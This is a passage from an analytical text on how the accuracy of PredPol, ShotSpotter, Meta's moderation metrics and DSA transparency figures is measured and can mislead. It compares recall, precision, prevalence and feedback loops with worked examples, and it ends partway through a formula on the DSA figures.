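Mohler and colleagues first tested whether the algorithm could forecast crime better than police analysts. In Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, an analyst and the algorithm each picked 20 boxes per 12-hour shift. The Kent analyst relied mainly on intelligence about known offenders, and the Los Angeles analysts on maps of recent crimes. To keep patrols from affecting the result, the researchers scored only forecasts that officers had not received.

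They counted a success whenever someone reported a target crime inside a box during the right shift. The published score is the share of all target crimes that fell in the boxes, a form of recall. The last column below instead divides the algorithm's successes by its approximate number of boxes, calculated from the trial's schedule.

| Police division | Crimes in algorithm's boxes | Crimes in analyst's boxes | Expected from random boxes | Crimes per 100 algorithm boxes |
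|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.0 |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did. Since both had the same number of boxes, it would have scored higher on either measure. But a patrol that spent a whole shift in one of its Los Angeles boxes would have had about a 1% chance of being there when a target crime occurred.

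It is less clear how much the earthquake mathematics contributed. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still in the same place a month later, compared with 3% of the analyst's, so the algorithm was largely picking out places with lasting problems. It also beat simple maps of the past three or seven days. Mohler and colleagues did not compare it in the trial with a plain count of crimes over the same year of data, although they cite earlier tests on historical data in which similar models did better than standard hotspot maps.

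The second part of the trial tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. On 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw decided whether officers received the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The researchers then estimated how daily crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. For the algorithm's boxes, they estimated one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 expected without those patrols. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant.

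This is weaker evidence than the forecasting result. Going by the published figures, the two estimates differ by only about 0.8 standard errors, so chance could easily explain the difference. The draw also determined which map officers got but not how long they patrolled. Officers visited boxes when they had time, and they would have had less time on days with many crimes. Patrol time could therefore be higher on days with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

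A direct comparison of the two kinds of day avoids that problem. In Foothill, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. (The published counts for Southwest leave out some shifts.) The trial is good evidence that the algorithm forecast recorded crime better than the analysts did, but it doesn't show that the algorithm prevented more of it.

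Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, and five, including the founders, held stock in it, as the paper discloses. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. Everyone who chose the success measure and analysed the results therefore had a tie to the vendor or to a police force in the trial.

### The check in Plainfield

The Markup scored the software again for *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), this time without the company's help. It used 23,760 forecasts the company made for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, between February and December 2018. Reporters obtained the city's crime reports and its records of where officers had been. They removed the 129 forecasts that coincided with a police visit, because a patrol might have prevented the crime, leaving 23,631 forecasts.

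A forecast counted as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime in the predicted place during the predicted shift. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives enough detail to calculate both kinds of score.

| | Forecasts that matched a crime | Crimes that matched a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 32 of 5,722 (0.6%) | 20 of 139 (14%) |
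| Burglary | about 0.1% of 10,141 | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| All forecast types | fewer than 100 of 23,631 (under 0.5%) | 34 of 336 (10%) |

The Markup led with the figure of under 0.5%. It also gave the 10% but called it less useful, since the software was meant to send officers to a place before a crime happened. Yet the 10% is the same kind of figure that Mohler and colleagues had published, and it is slightly higher than their best result. The difference between "9.8%" in the trial and "under 0.5%" in the news coverage is mostly due to a change of denominator, as with the London cameras.

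The share of correct forecasts was low partly because the company issued 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield, where people reported about one crime a day of the types it was forecasting. If each crime could match only one forecast, at most 1.4% of the forecasts could have been correct. The actual limit was somewhat higher because forecasts overlapped. The company had warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

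The Markup concluded that the software did only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not calculate what random boxes would have caught in Plainfield. It used boxes 600 feet across instead of 500 to allow for imprecise addresses, which favored the company by making each box 44% larger in area. The Plainfield check is also hard to compare with the field trial because they covered different towns, crimes and shares of land. Unlike the field trial, it did not include a rival forecast for the same streets. The Markup has published its code and data, so someone else could still add one.

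Geolitica did not answer The Markup's questions, but Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said of the software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." The department had paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who praised a forecast that had come within ten feet of a restaurant robbery. Guarino did not know of the incident. Even if it happened as described, one success among thousands of forecasts does not show how accurate the software is.

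### Forecasts that patrols may have prevented

The Markup's decision to drop the boxes that officers had visited shows why this kind of software is hard to score. If a crime happens in a box, the forecast counts as correct, and if police visit and no crime happens, the company can say the visit deterred it. Only a box with no crime and no patrol clearly counts against the forecast, and identifying those boxes requires reliable patrol records. Of the 38 agencies in The Markup's investigation, only Plainfield supplied more than a few days of such records.

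Los Angeles had far more data, but they were not reliable enough to show whether PredPol had reduced vehicle crime. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined that question in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). One set of records showed that patrol time in the boxes rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018, while vehicle crime fell by 3%. A second set, based on location trackers in police cars, gave very different totals. In the Devonshire area, the first set showed 3,877 hours and the second showed 901. In the Harbor area, the first showed 9 hours and the second showed 373.

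The first system depended on officers logging in and out of a box, which they sometimes forgot to do. The most visited box in January 2019, with 458 visits, contained a police facility, so the trackers had apparently counted cars coming and going there as crime-prevention visits. About 74% of all visits that month lasted less than a minute.

The inspector general therefore drew no conclusion about whether PredPol worked, and recommended that the department reconcile its records and seek independent evaluations. Police chief Michel Moore told the commission that he was thankful for the report (CNN, 2019). By then the department had used PredPol for more than seven years. The inspector general cited only two published evaluations, both studies of the trial by Mohler and colleagues.

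### How patrols can confirm a forecast

Patrols can also make a forecast look better than it was. Some offences, such as drug possession, rarely enter police records unless an officer happens to see them. That allows a feedback loop:

1. The software ranks districts by the number of incidents in past police records.
2. Police send more patrols to the districts at the top.
3. Officers there notice and record offences that nobody would have reported. Similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded.
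4. The new records go into the software, which ranks the same districts higher still.

Anyone who compares the forecasts with the records will then find that they agree, whether or not those districts have more crime.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They estimated drug crime independently of the police by combining a national health survey with a statistical model of the city's population. Their estimates suggested drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two groups of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

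Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. Police following its forecasts would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Next, Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by increasing the number of observed crimes by 20% in each square where the algorithm sent police and feeding the result back in. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly placed most crime in the squares it had already chosen.

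The 20% was an assumption, and the survey estimates placed drug use at people's homes, which is not always where it happens. Lum defended the approach in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She noted that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, because extra records from targeted squares would distort the data even if the data had been perfect at the start.

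The mismatch between drug use and drug arrests, which also came up in the debate over COMPAS, extends beyond Oakland. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared recorded marijuana offences with how often people reported using the drug in a survey. In about 70% of the roughly 2,080 counties studied, police recorded black people's use at more than twice the rate of white people's. Buying habits explain some of the difference, since young black men bought marijuana more often in public and from strangers. When Butcher and colleagues used public purchases as the baseline, the share of counties with a ratio above two fell to 28%.

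### A small numerical run

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a model to work out how far the loop can go. In the model, an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts, and each ball represents a past crime record. Every day someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer will go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

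If the two districts have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, from no patrols in the first district to all of them. If the rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate is certain to get all the patrols eventually, as when the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other.

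Ensign and colleagues ran their model on data from the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. They estimated the true rates of drug use at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first district should get 56.7% of the patrols.

A simpler version shows how the split moves away from that figure. Suppose police divide 100 patrols each month in proportion to the previous month's records, starting with the 609 and 379. Each patrol records 3.69 incidents in the first district or 2.82 in the second. In the first month, 61.6 patrols record about 227 incidents in the first district, and 38.4 record about 108 in the second. The first district now has 67.8% of the records, so it gets 67.8 patrols in the second month.

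| Month | Patrols in first district | Patrols in second district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6 | 38.4 |
| 2 | 67.8 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 78.3 | 21.7 |
| 7 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| 13 | 97.6 | 2.4 |

After a year, the second district has almost disappeared from the records, although it still has 43% of the drug use. The example involves no misconduct, since officers record every offence they find and the software correctly predicts where they will find the next ones.

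Reports from the public slow the feedback loop, because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports count as much as officers' own discoveries and reflect true crime rates, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first district about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 56.7%, instead of 100%. The runaway loop therefore depends on crimes that police discover themselves. For crimes that victims usually report, the distortion could be small, unless victims report more often in some places than in others.

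Ensign and colleagues also proposed a remedy: discarding discovered incidents in proportion to the patrols. If the officer goes to a district 90% of the time, their method leaves out 90% of the incidents discovered there. In their simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the true split. But a department can do this only if it knows which incidents its officers discovered and where they had been. Plainfield's crime reports did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported the incident, and Los Angeles had two incompatible records of its patrols.

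There is little direct evidence that the loop occurred in practice. Visits in Los Angeles usually lasted under a minute, which gave officers little time to discover anything. In 11 cities with arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. A second study of the Los Angeles trial, summarised by the inspector general, found no significant difference in the proportion of minority arrests when officers used the algorithm instead of the analysts' maps, but both could have shared the same bias.

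### The company's reply on drug crime

PredPol's main defence was that it did not use the kind of data that causes the loop. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the software relied on crimes reported by victims, such as burglary and car theft. The company told new clients to leave out "event types without clear victimization that can include officer discretion", such as drug offences.

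This answers the simulations well, since they were about drug crime. But the company left compliance to its clients. The Markup found four agencies, in Indiana, Illinois, New Jersey and California, that had used the software to forecast drug crimes anyway. The police chief in one of them, Piscataway, New Jersey, did not remember any advice against it. MacDonald said that if agencies added other types of crime later, "that is up to them". Experts and police also told The Markup that the data feeds included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public.

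Victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020, according to federal surveys that The Markup cites. White victims of violence were less likely than black or Latino victims to go to the police, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Forecasts trained on reports will therefore tend to understate crime in richer and whiter areas. A check against later reports, such as the one in Plainfield, can't detect this, because the later reports undercount crime in the same areas.

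The company's founders encountered this problem in 2018. They calculated that the algorithm would have targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones, and designed a modified version that spread its forecasts more evenly. The new version was less accurate when measured against later crime reports. MacDonald said the company did not adopt such a change because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. He may have been right, but no one could confirm that from crime reports alone.

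By September 2023, Geolitica was preparing to close at the end of the year, though it had not announced this on its website. SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-planning product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

### ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter locates loud bangs by comparing when and from what direction the sound reached each of its sensors. An algorithm flags possible gunshots, then a company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The employee is supposed to filter out fireworks, a known source of error. So the company has judged every alert to be gunfire before the police hear of it.

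Chicago became ShotSpotter's largest customer in 2018, with a three-year, $33 million contract covering 12 police districts. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the city's Office of Inspector General traced what happened after each of the 50,176 alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021.

| Outcome on record | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
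|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Response recorded, no such evidence | 37,274 | 74.3% |
| No outcome recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

Police found evidence of a gun crime after 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome. If they had also found it after every alert without a recorded outcome, the share of all alerts would have been 26%. The inspector general concluded that responses to alerts rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime, but did not claim that the other alerts were false.

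Some critics counted every ShotSpotter alert without evidence as a failure. SoundThinking responded in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that police may find no evidence of real gunfire because they arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter picks up the casings, or witnesses leave or refuse to talk. The same problems arise when a resident calls 911 to report gunfire. These points are reasonable, so the 9.1% of alerts for which police found evidence is a minimum for how often the system is right and a poor estimate of the actual rate.

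SoundThinking, by contrast, says that audits have put ShotSpotter's accuracy above 97%, and that its contracts guarantee 90%, with financial penalties if the system falls short. It also cites a false positive rate of 0.5% across all customers over four years, calculated by the firm Edgeworth Analytics. The company appears to divide false alerts by total alerts, which would make this a false discovery rate. At that rate, about 250 of Chicago's 50,176 alerts would be false.

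### Who reports a false alert

SoundThinking defines a false positive as an alert sent when there was no gunfire. That definition is right, but someone has to establish that no gun was fired, and the company's reply does not explain how anyone did. An officer may occasionally find spent fireworks or meet the person who set them off, but usually finds only an empty street.

If the score relies on customers to report mistakes, every unreported mistake counts as a success. Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts, 300 of them false, and police can identify and report only 30 of those. The company would then record 30 errors and an accuracy of 97%, when the true figure is 70%. Police have little reason to file a report each time they find nothing, particularly if they accept that a lack of evidence at the scene doesn't prove the alert was false.

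SoundThinking uses similar reasoning in its reply. It notes that the Chicago police had not indicated that false alerts were a continuing problem, and argues that officers would soon stop trusting a system that kept sending them out for nothing. But officers who believe that real gunfire often leaves no trace would have no way of noticing that an alert was false. The company also argues that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. The recording is evidence, and an independent expert could assess it. But if the company's own reading of it is accepted as proof, every alert counts as confirmed.

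The true share of false alerts in Chicago could therefore lie almost anywhere between SoundThinking's half a percent and the roughly 90% that its critics inferred. Comparing the alerts with 911 calls about gunfire would narrow the range. If police found evidence after a similar share of those calls, ShotSpotter's low rate would reflect the difficulty of finding evidence on the street more than errors by the sensors. A more direct test would be to fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, which would also show how many real shots the system misses.

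Other research has used ShotSpotter alerts as ground truth. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a 2016 Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter data to count shootings in Washington, DC, and found that only 12.4% led to a 911 call. The alerts' error rate is unknown. If half of them had been false, and residents had called only about real gunfire, the true share would have been about 25%, and residents would have been twice as likely to call the police as the study suggested.

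The alerts also influenced how officers treated people. In Chicago, 1,056 alerts led directly to at least one recorded street stop. The inspector general found another 1,366 stops whose reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a specific alert. In a sample of these reports, many officers referred to the general number of alerts in the area. They were using a neighbourhood's record of alerts as part of the reason to stop someone there, whether or not the alerts were correct. This loosely resembles PredPol's feedback loop, because alerts bring suspicion and the stops that follow add to the police record.

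Some of the system's effects can be measured without deciding which alerts were true. According to SoundThinking's own analysis, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did in the period the inspector general studied. The analysis does not show how many of the victims survived because help came sooner. The independent studies that the inspector general cites are less favourable. After St. Louis installed the sensors, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% and 911 calls about shots fell by about 30%, but researchers could not attribute any significant reduction in crime to the system. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offences. Chicago had extended its contract to August 2023 before the inspector general's figures came out.

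## Meta's own counts of harmful posts and mistaken removals

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decides what counts as hate speech or bullying, removes posts that break its rules, and has reviewers label samples of posts to check the results. It therefore writes the definitions behind its own scores, unlike SoundThinking, whose staff judge whether a bang was gunfire but have no say in what gunfire is. Meta has published its scores since May 2018 in its Community Standards Enforcement Report, which now comes out twice a year.

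Each label records whether a post broke one of Meta's rules, as interpreted in its guidelines for reviewers. A "violation" exists only because Meta has a rule against it, so if Meta rewrites the rule, the correct label changes too. An arrest, by contrast, is a proxy for something that happened independently of the police.

### Proactive rate and prevalence

The proactive rate is the share of content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. Acting on a post usually means removing it, but can also mean covering it with a warning. Prevalence is the share of all views that are of content that breaks the rules. Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of views, so a widely seen post counts for more than one few people saw. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, gave the first prevalence figure for hate speech on Facebook, about 10 or 11 views in 10,000.

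Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts in a day and the company removes 500 of them. Its software found 485 of those, and users reported the other 15. Suppose also that each of the 10,000 posts gets ten views, including those later removed, and that people view content of all kinds 100 million times that day.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 485 / 500 removals | 97% |
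| Recall | 500 / 10,000 hateful posts | 5% |
| Prevalence | 100,000 / 100 million views | 0.1% |

The 9,500 posts that stay up have no effect on the proactive rate. The company could raise the rate to 100% by ignoring the 15 user reports, but ignoring them would leave more hate speech on the site. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) acknowledges that the rate leaves out violations the company never detected, but describes it as an indicator of how effectively Meta detects violations.

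### The documents Frances Haugen disclosed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents. One contained an estimate that the company took action on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. At the time, Facebook was reporting a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech. Both hate speech figures could be accurate, as in the example above, but nobody outside the company could have calculated the lower one from the higher one.

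Facebook (2021) replied that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and does not reflect the company's efforts to show harmful posts to fewer people. It called prevalence its most important metric. The prevalence of hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2020 to 0.02% in early 2022.

Prevalence is the better measure of what users see, because it includes the posts that moderators missed, but it can't replace recall. If the company in the example pushed every hateful post so far down people's feeds that it got one view instead of ten, prevalence would fall to 0.01% with the same 9,500 posts still up. Most users would benefit, though a person threatened by name in one of those posts might not.

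A worldwide average can also hide a local crisis. If hate speech in a country with 1% of all views rose fiftyfold, from 0.02% of views there to 1%, the global figure would rise only from 0.02% to 0.03%.

Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) explains that bullying prevalence covers only cases that reviewers can judge without further information, such as a report from the victim. The figure therefore leaves out some violations, like a nickname or an old photograph that may seem cruel only to someone who knows the history.

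Facebook (2019) compared prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content, to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. Both are estimated by sampling, but unlike a factory, which can't change what nitrogen dioxide is, Meta can change what counts as a violation.

### What the 2019 and 2022 reviewers could check

Meta has twice asked outsiders to review these figures. Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, said in Meta's *Quarterly Integrity Update Press Call* (2022) that the 2019 review considered whether the company was asking the right questions, and the 2022 review whether its answers were correct.

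Seven academics, led by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, carried out the first review as the Data Transparency Advisory Group. Facebook paid them a fixed fee in advance so that their pay could not depend on their conclusions, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019). Facebook gave them confidential details of how it sampled and labelled posts and let them question its engineers, but it did not give them access to user data. Facebook's *Exploring Feedback from Data and Governance Experts* (2019) states that the group "was not set up to audit Facebook's data labeling".

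The academics found the metrics reasonable. They also thought Facebook's system for checking its reviewers' accuracy was well designed "if executed as described", as Plumb (2019) put it in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, though they could not find out whether Facebook followed the description. Several of their 15 recommendations nevertheless dealt with the labels and the rules behind them.

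| The group's advice | Facebook's reply in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Publish accuracy rates | Hard to define when reasonable people disagree about a post; looking for a suitable measure |
| Compare reviewers' judgements with users' own reading of the rules | Not a meaningful measure, since users often don't know the rules |
| Report removals as a share of all violating posts | Would depend on a new count of violating posts, which was not a priority |
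| Account for rule changes when reporting trends | Agreed; exploring how |
| Release anonymised data behind the figures | Exploring ways to do so |

Reporting removals as a share of all violating posts would have given the public a figure for recall two years before Haugen's disclosures. Comparing the labels with users' readings would have been the only check on them from outside the company. It could have revealed rules that users understood differently from reviewers, although Facebook reasonably objected that a user who has never read a rule cannot show that a reviewer misapplied it.

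The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) carried out the second review, which covered the last quarter of 2021. It recalculated figures and examined Meta's controls over the data. According to Meta's summary of the scope (2022), one control was to compute each metric twice and investigate any difference above 0.1%. EY concluded that Meta had stated the figures fairly in all material respects.

EY's opinion in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) gives no assurance over Meta's "enforcement policies and its identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content". EY did not examine the appendix where Meta says that two reviewers label each item in a prevalence sample and a third breaks ties. EY could have reached the same conclusion even if the reviewers had all misread a rule in the same way.

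Meta said it had commissioned the assessment because it did not believe in grading its own homework. But Meta still labeled the posts, and EY checked the calculations. Neither review could overrule Meta's labels or its rules. European law has since introduced compulsory audits and outside appeals.

### The changes of January 2025

Both reviews took place before Meta published any estimate of how many of its removals were wrong, so the closest available figure was the number of posts it restored. In the quarter that EY examined, Meta acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook and restored 293,000, or 1.7%. But Meta can restore only the mistakes it learns about, usually through an appeal or a second look, so the true error rate could have been much higher. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report Q1 2022* (2022), Meta promised to publish figures on mistakes.

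Three years later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a rough estimate that one to two in ten of the millions of daily removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large spam attacks.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Its software would focus on illegal and high-severity content, and for less serious violations the company would rely more on user reports before acting. Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted.

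Meta said it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

### Four ways to halve the number of mistakes

The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. Suppose a company makes 1,000 removals and 15% of them, the midpoint of Meta's estimate, are wrong. It could reduce its mistakes from 150 to 75 by making fewer removals, lowering the share that are wrong, or both.

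| | Removals | Mistakes | Correct removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 85% |
| Better enforcement | 925 | 75 | 850 | 92% |
| Less enforcement | 500 | 75 | 425 | 85% |
| Narrower rules | 700 | 75 | 625 | 89% |
| More lenient grading | 1,000 | 75 | 925 | 93% |

The company can halve its mistaken removals by enforcing better, which still removes the same violating posts, or by enforcing less, which also halves the removals of violating posts and leaves up 425 that it would once have removed. Conversely, Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns that more removals produce more mistakes even when precision is stable.

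The third route is to drop a rule that is hard to apply. In the table, that rule accounted for 300 removals, 75 of them wrong. Precision rises once those removals stop, even though the remaining rules are applied no more accurately than before. The software also has to stop enforcing the dropped rule. Otherwise, its removals of posts the company now allows would count as mistakes, and the number of mistakes would rise.

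In the last row, the company removes the same 1,000 posts as before. The people who grade the removals now read the rules more broadly, so they approve half of the removals they would previously have called wrong.

Meta's list of changes suggests a mixture of better enforcement and less enforcement. Meta gave some classifiers additional signals to improve their accuracy. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more confidence before removing a post. These last two steps prevent mistakes but also tend to let more violating posts through. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals fell by as much as 50%, including those for hateful content and bullying. A fall of that size could by itself halve the number of mistakes, though the figure is not specific to the United States.

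Fewer removals can also be a sign of better judgement. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) reported that the company acted on 10.6 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook, down from 13.5 million the quarter before. Meta attributed the drop to its software becoming better at recognising jokes between friends. The proactive rate fell too, so a lower rate doesn't always mean the system got worse.

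Meta's main evidence that the 2025 changes had done little harm was that prevalence stayed about level for most types of violation. The digital rights group SMEX objected that the new rules had changed what counted as a violation, so the figures probably did not show what was happening on the platforms. This objection is strong for hate speech, because a post that Meta now permits adds nothing to prevalence, however many people see it.

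Outside hate speech, some figures got worse. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% of views in one quarter, and Meta attributed this partly to its work to reduce mistakes.

Outsiders would need several figures to tell better enforcement from less enforcement: the number of removals and the precision for each rule and country, before and after the change, and an estimate of how many violating posts stayed up. Reviewers could isolate the effect of the new rules by labeling the same posts twice, once under the December 2024 rules and once under the current ones.

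Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that in 2020 the company stopped classifying "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and adjusted its earlier counts of removals to match. To detect a change in the graders rather than in the rules, Meta could slip a fixed set of old posts into their queue every quarter and publish the share they call violating. If that share moved while the rules stayed the same, the graders would have changed.

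### Precision and prevalence up to 2026

The first official precision figures came out in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. This number is much smaller because it divides by all content, just as the Metropolitan Police divides by every face its cameras scanned. With hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, even 0.1% would be more than 100 million mistakes.

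These figures are close to the top of the range implied by Meta's December 2024 estimate, 80 to 90% correct, so worldwide precision may have improved a lot or hardly at all. Better precision alone also seems unlikely to have cut American mistakes by 75%. If the share of United States removals that were wrong had fallen from 15% to 10%, mistakes per removal would have fallen by only a third, and Meta would also have had to make over 60% fewer removals to reach 75%.

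To measure precision, reviewers label a sample of removed posts against Meta's policies. Meta's *Precision* (2025) states that the company "may have two people review a sample". This is a weaker commitment than the one it described for prevalence in 2022, which was two reviewers for every item. The published method includes a 95% confidence range, but the range covers only random sampling error and would not widen if all the reviewers misread a rule in the same way.

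Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Before then, a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Prevalence has been less steady for violent and graphic content on Facebook, and Meta has given a different reason almost every time it moved.

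| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months. Because the labelling changed partway through, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from users seeing more violations and how much came from reviewers spotting more of them. If the new training helped reviewers catch violations they had previously missed, the earlier figures were too low, including the ones Meta used to argue that the January changes had done little harm.

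The same training could have affected precision. Reviewers who find more violations among the posts people view would probably also find more among the posts Meta has removed, and so approve more of the removals. Meta published its first precision figures for the quarter in which it retrained the people who label prevalence samples, but it linked the training only to prevalence.

Software now does some of the labelling. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. In the following report, it credited large language models with closing gaps in enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in six months. If similar models are used to remove nudity and to measure it, any nudity that both fail to recognise will stay on the site and be left out of the prevalence figure.

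Pinterest describes such a system in more detail in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). A language model labels a daily sample of what users saw, following written policy instructions, and Pinterest checks the model against a gold set, a collection of items with trusted labels. Using a model makes daily measurement affordable, while human labelling is often too expensive. A good gold set can also show when the model has drifted from the policy. But someone still has to label the gold set, and the check doesn't cover types of posts that are missing from it. Meta could look for such gaps by having people label part of every sample without seeing the model's answers, and publishing how often the people and the model disagree.

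## Audits and outside appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires several things that Meta had done by choice. Large platforms must publish error rates for their automated moderation, pay an outside firm to audit them every year, and tell users about independent bodies that can review a moderation decision. The strictest duties apply to services that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month. The European Commission enforces those duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in the legal summary *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, classified as a search engine, to the list of services subject to the strictest duties.

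The platforms still write most of the rules behind the labels. According to European Commission figures, 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions.

### Accuracy, precision and recall on eight platforms

Article 15 of the Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it errs. Most of the other required figures are counts of removals and appeals, which can't show how many decisions were right. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traces the choice of those counts to the companies. In 2020 the Commission asked companies which figures they already published, and the list in the final law is very similar.

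A standard reporting template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports that used it were due in late February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). Platforms must now report precision, recall and accuracy (the share of all decisions to flag or not flag that were correct). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the results for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The last column below is estimated from the other three.

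| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of test cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
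| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

For every violating post in the test, a system misses 1 − recall and wrongly flags recall × (1 − precision)/precision harmless ones. Dividing the overall error rate by the sum of those two terms gives the share of test cases that broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

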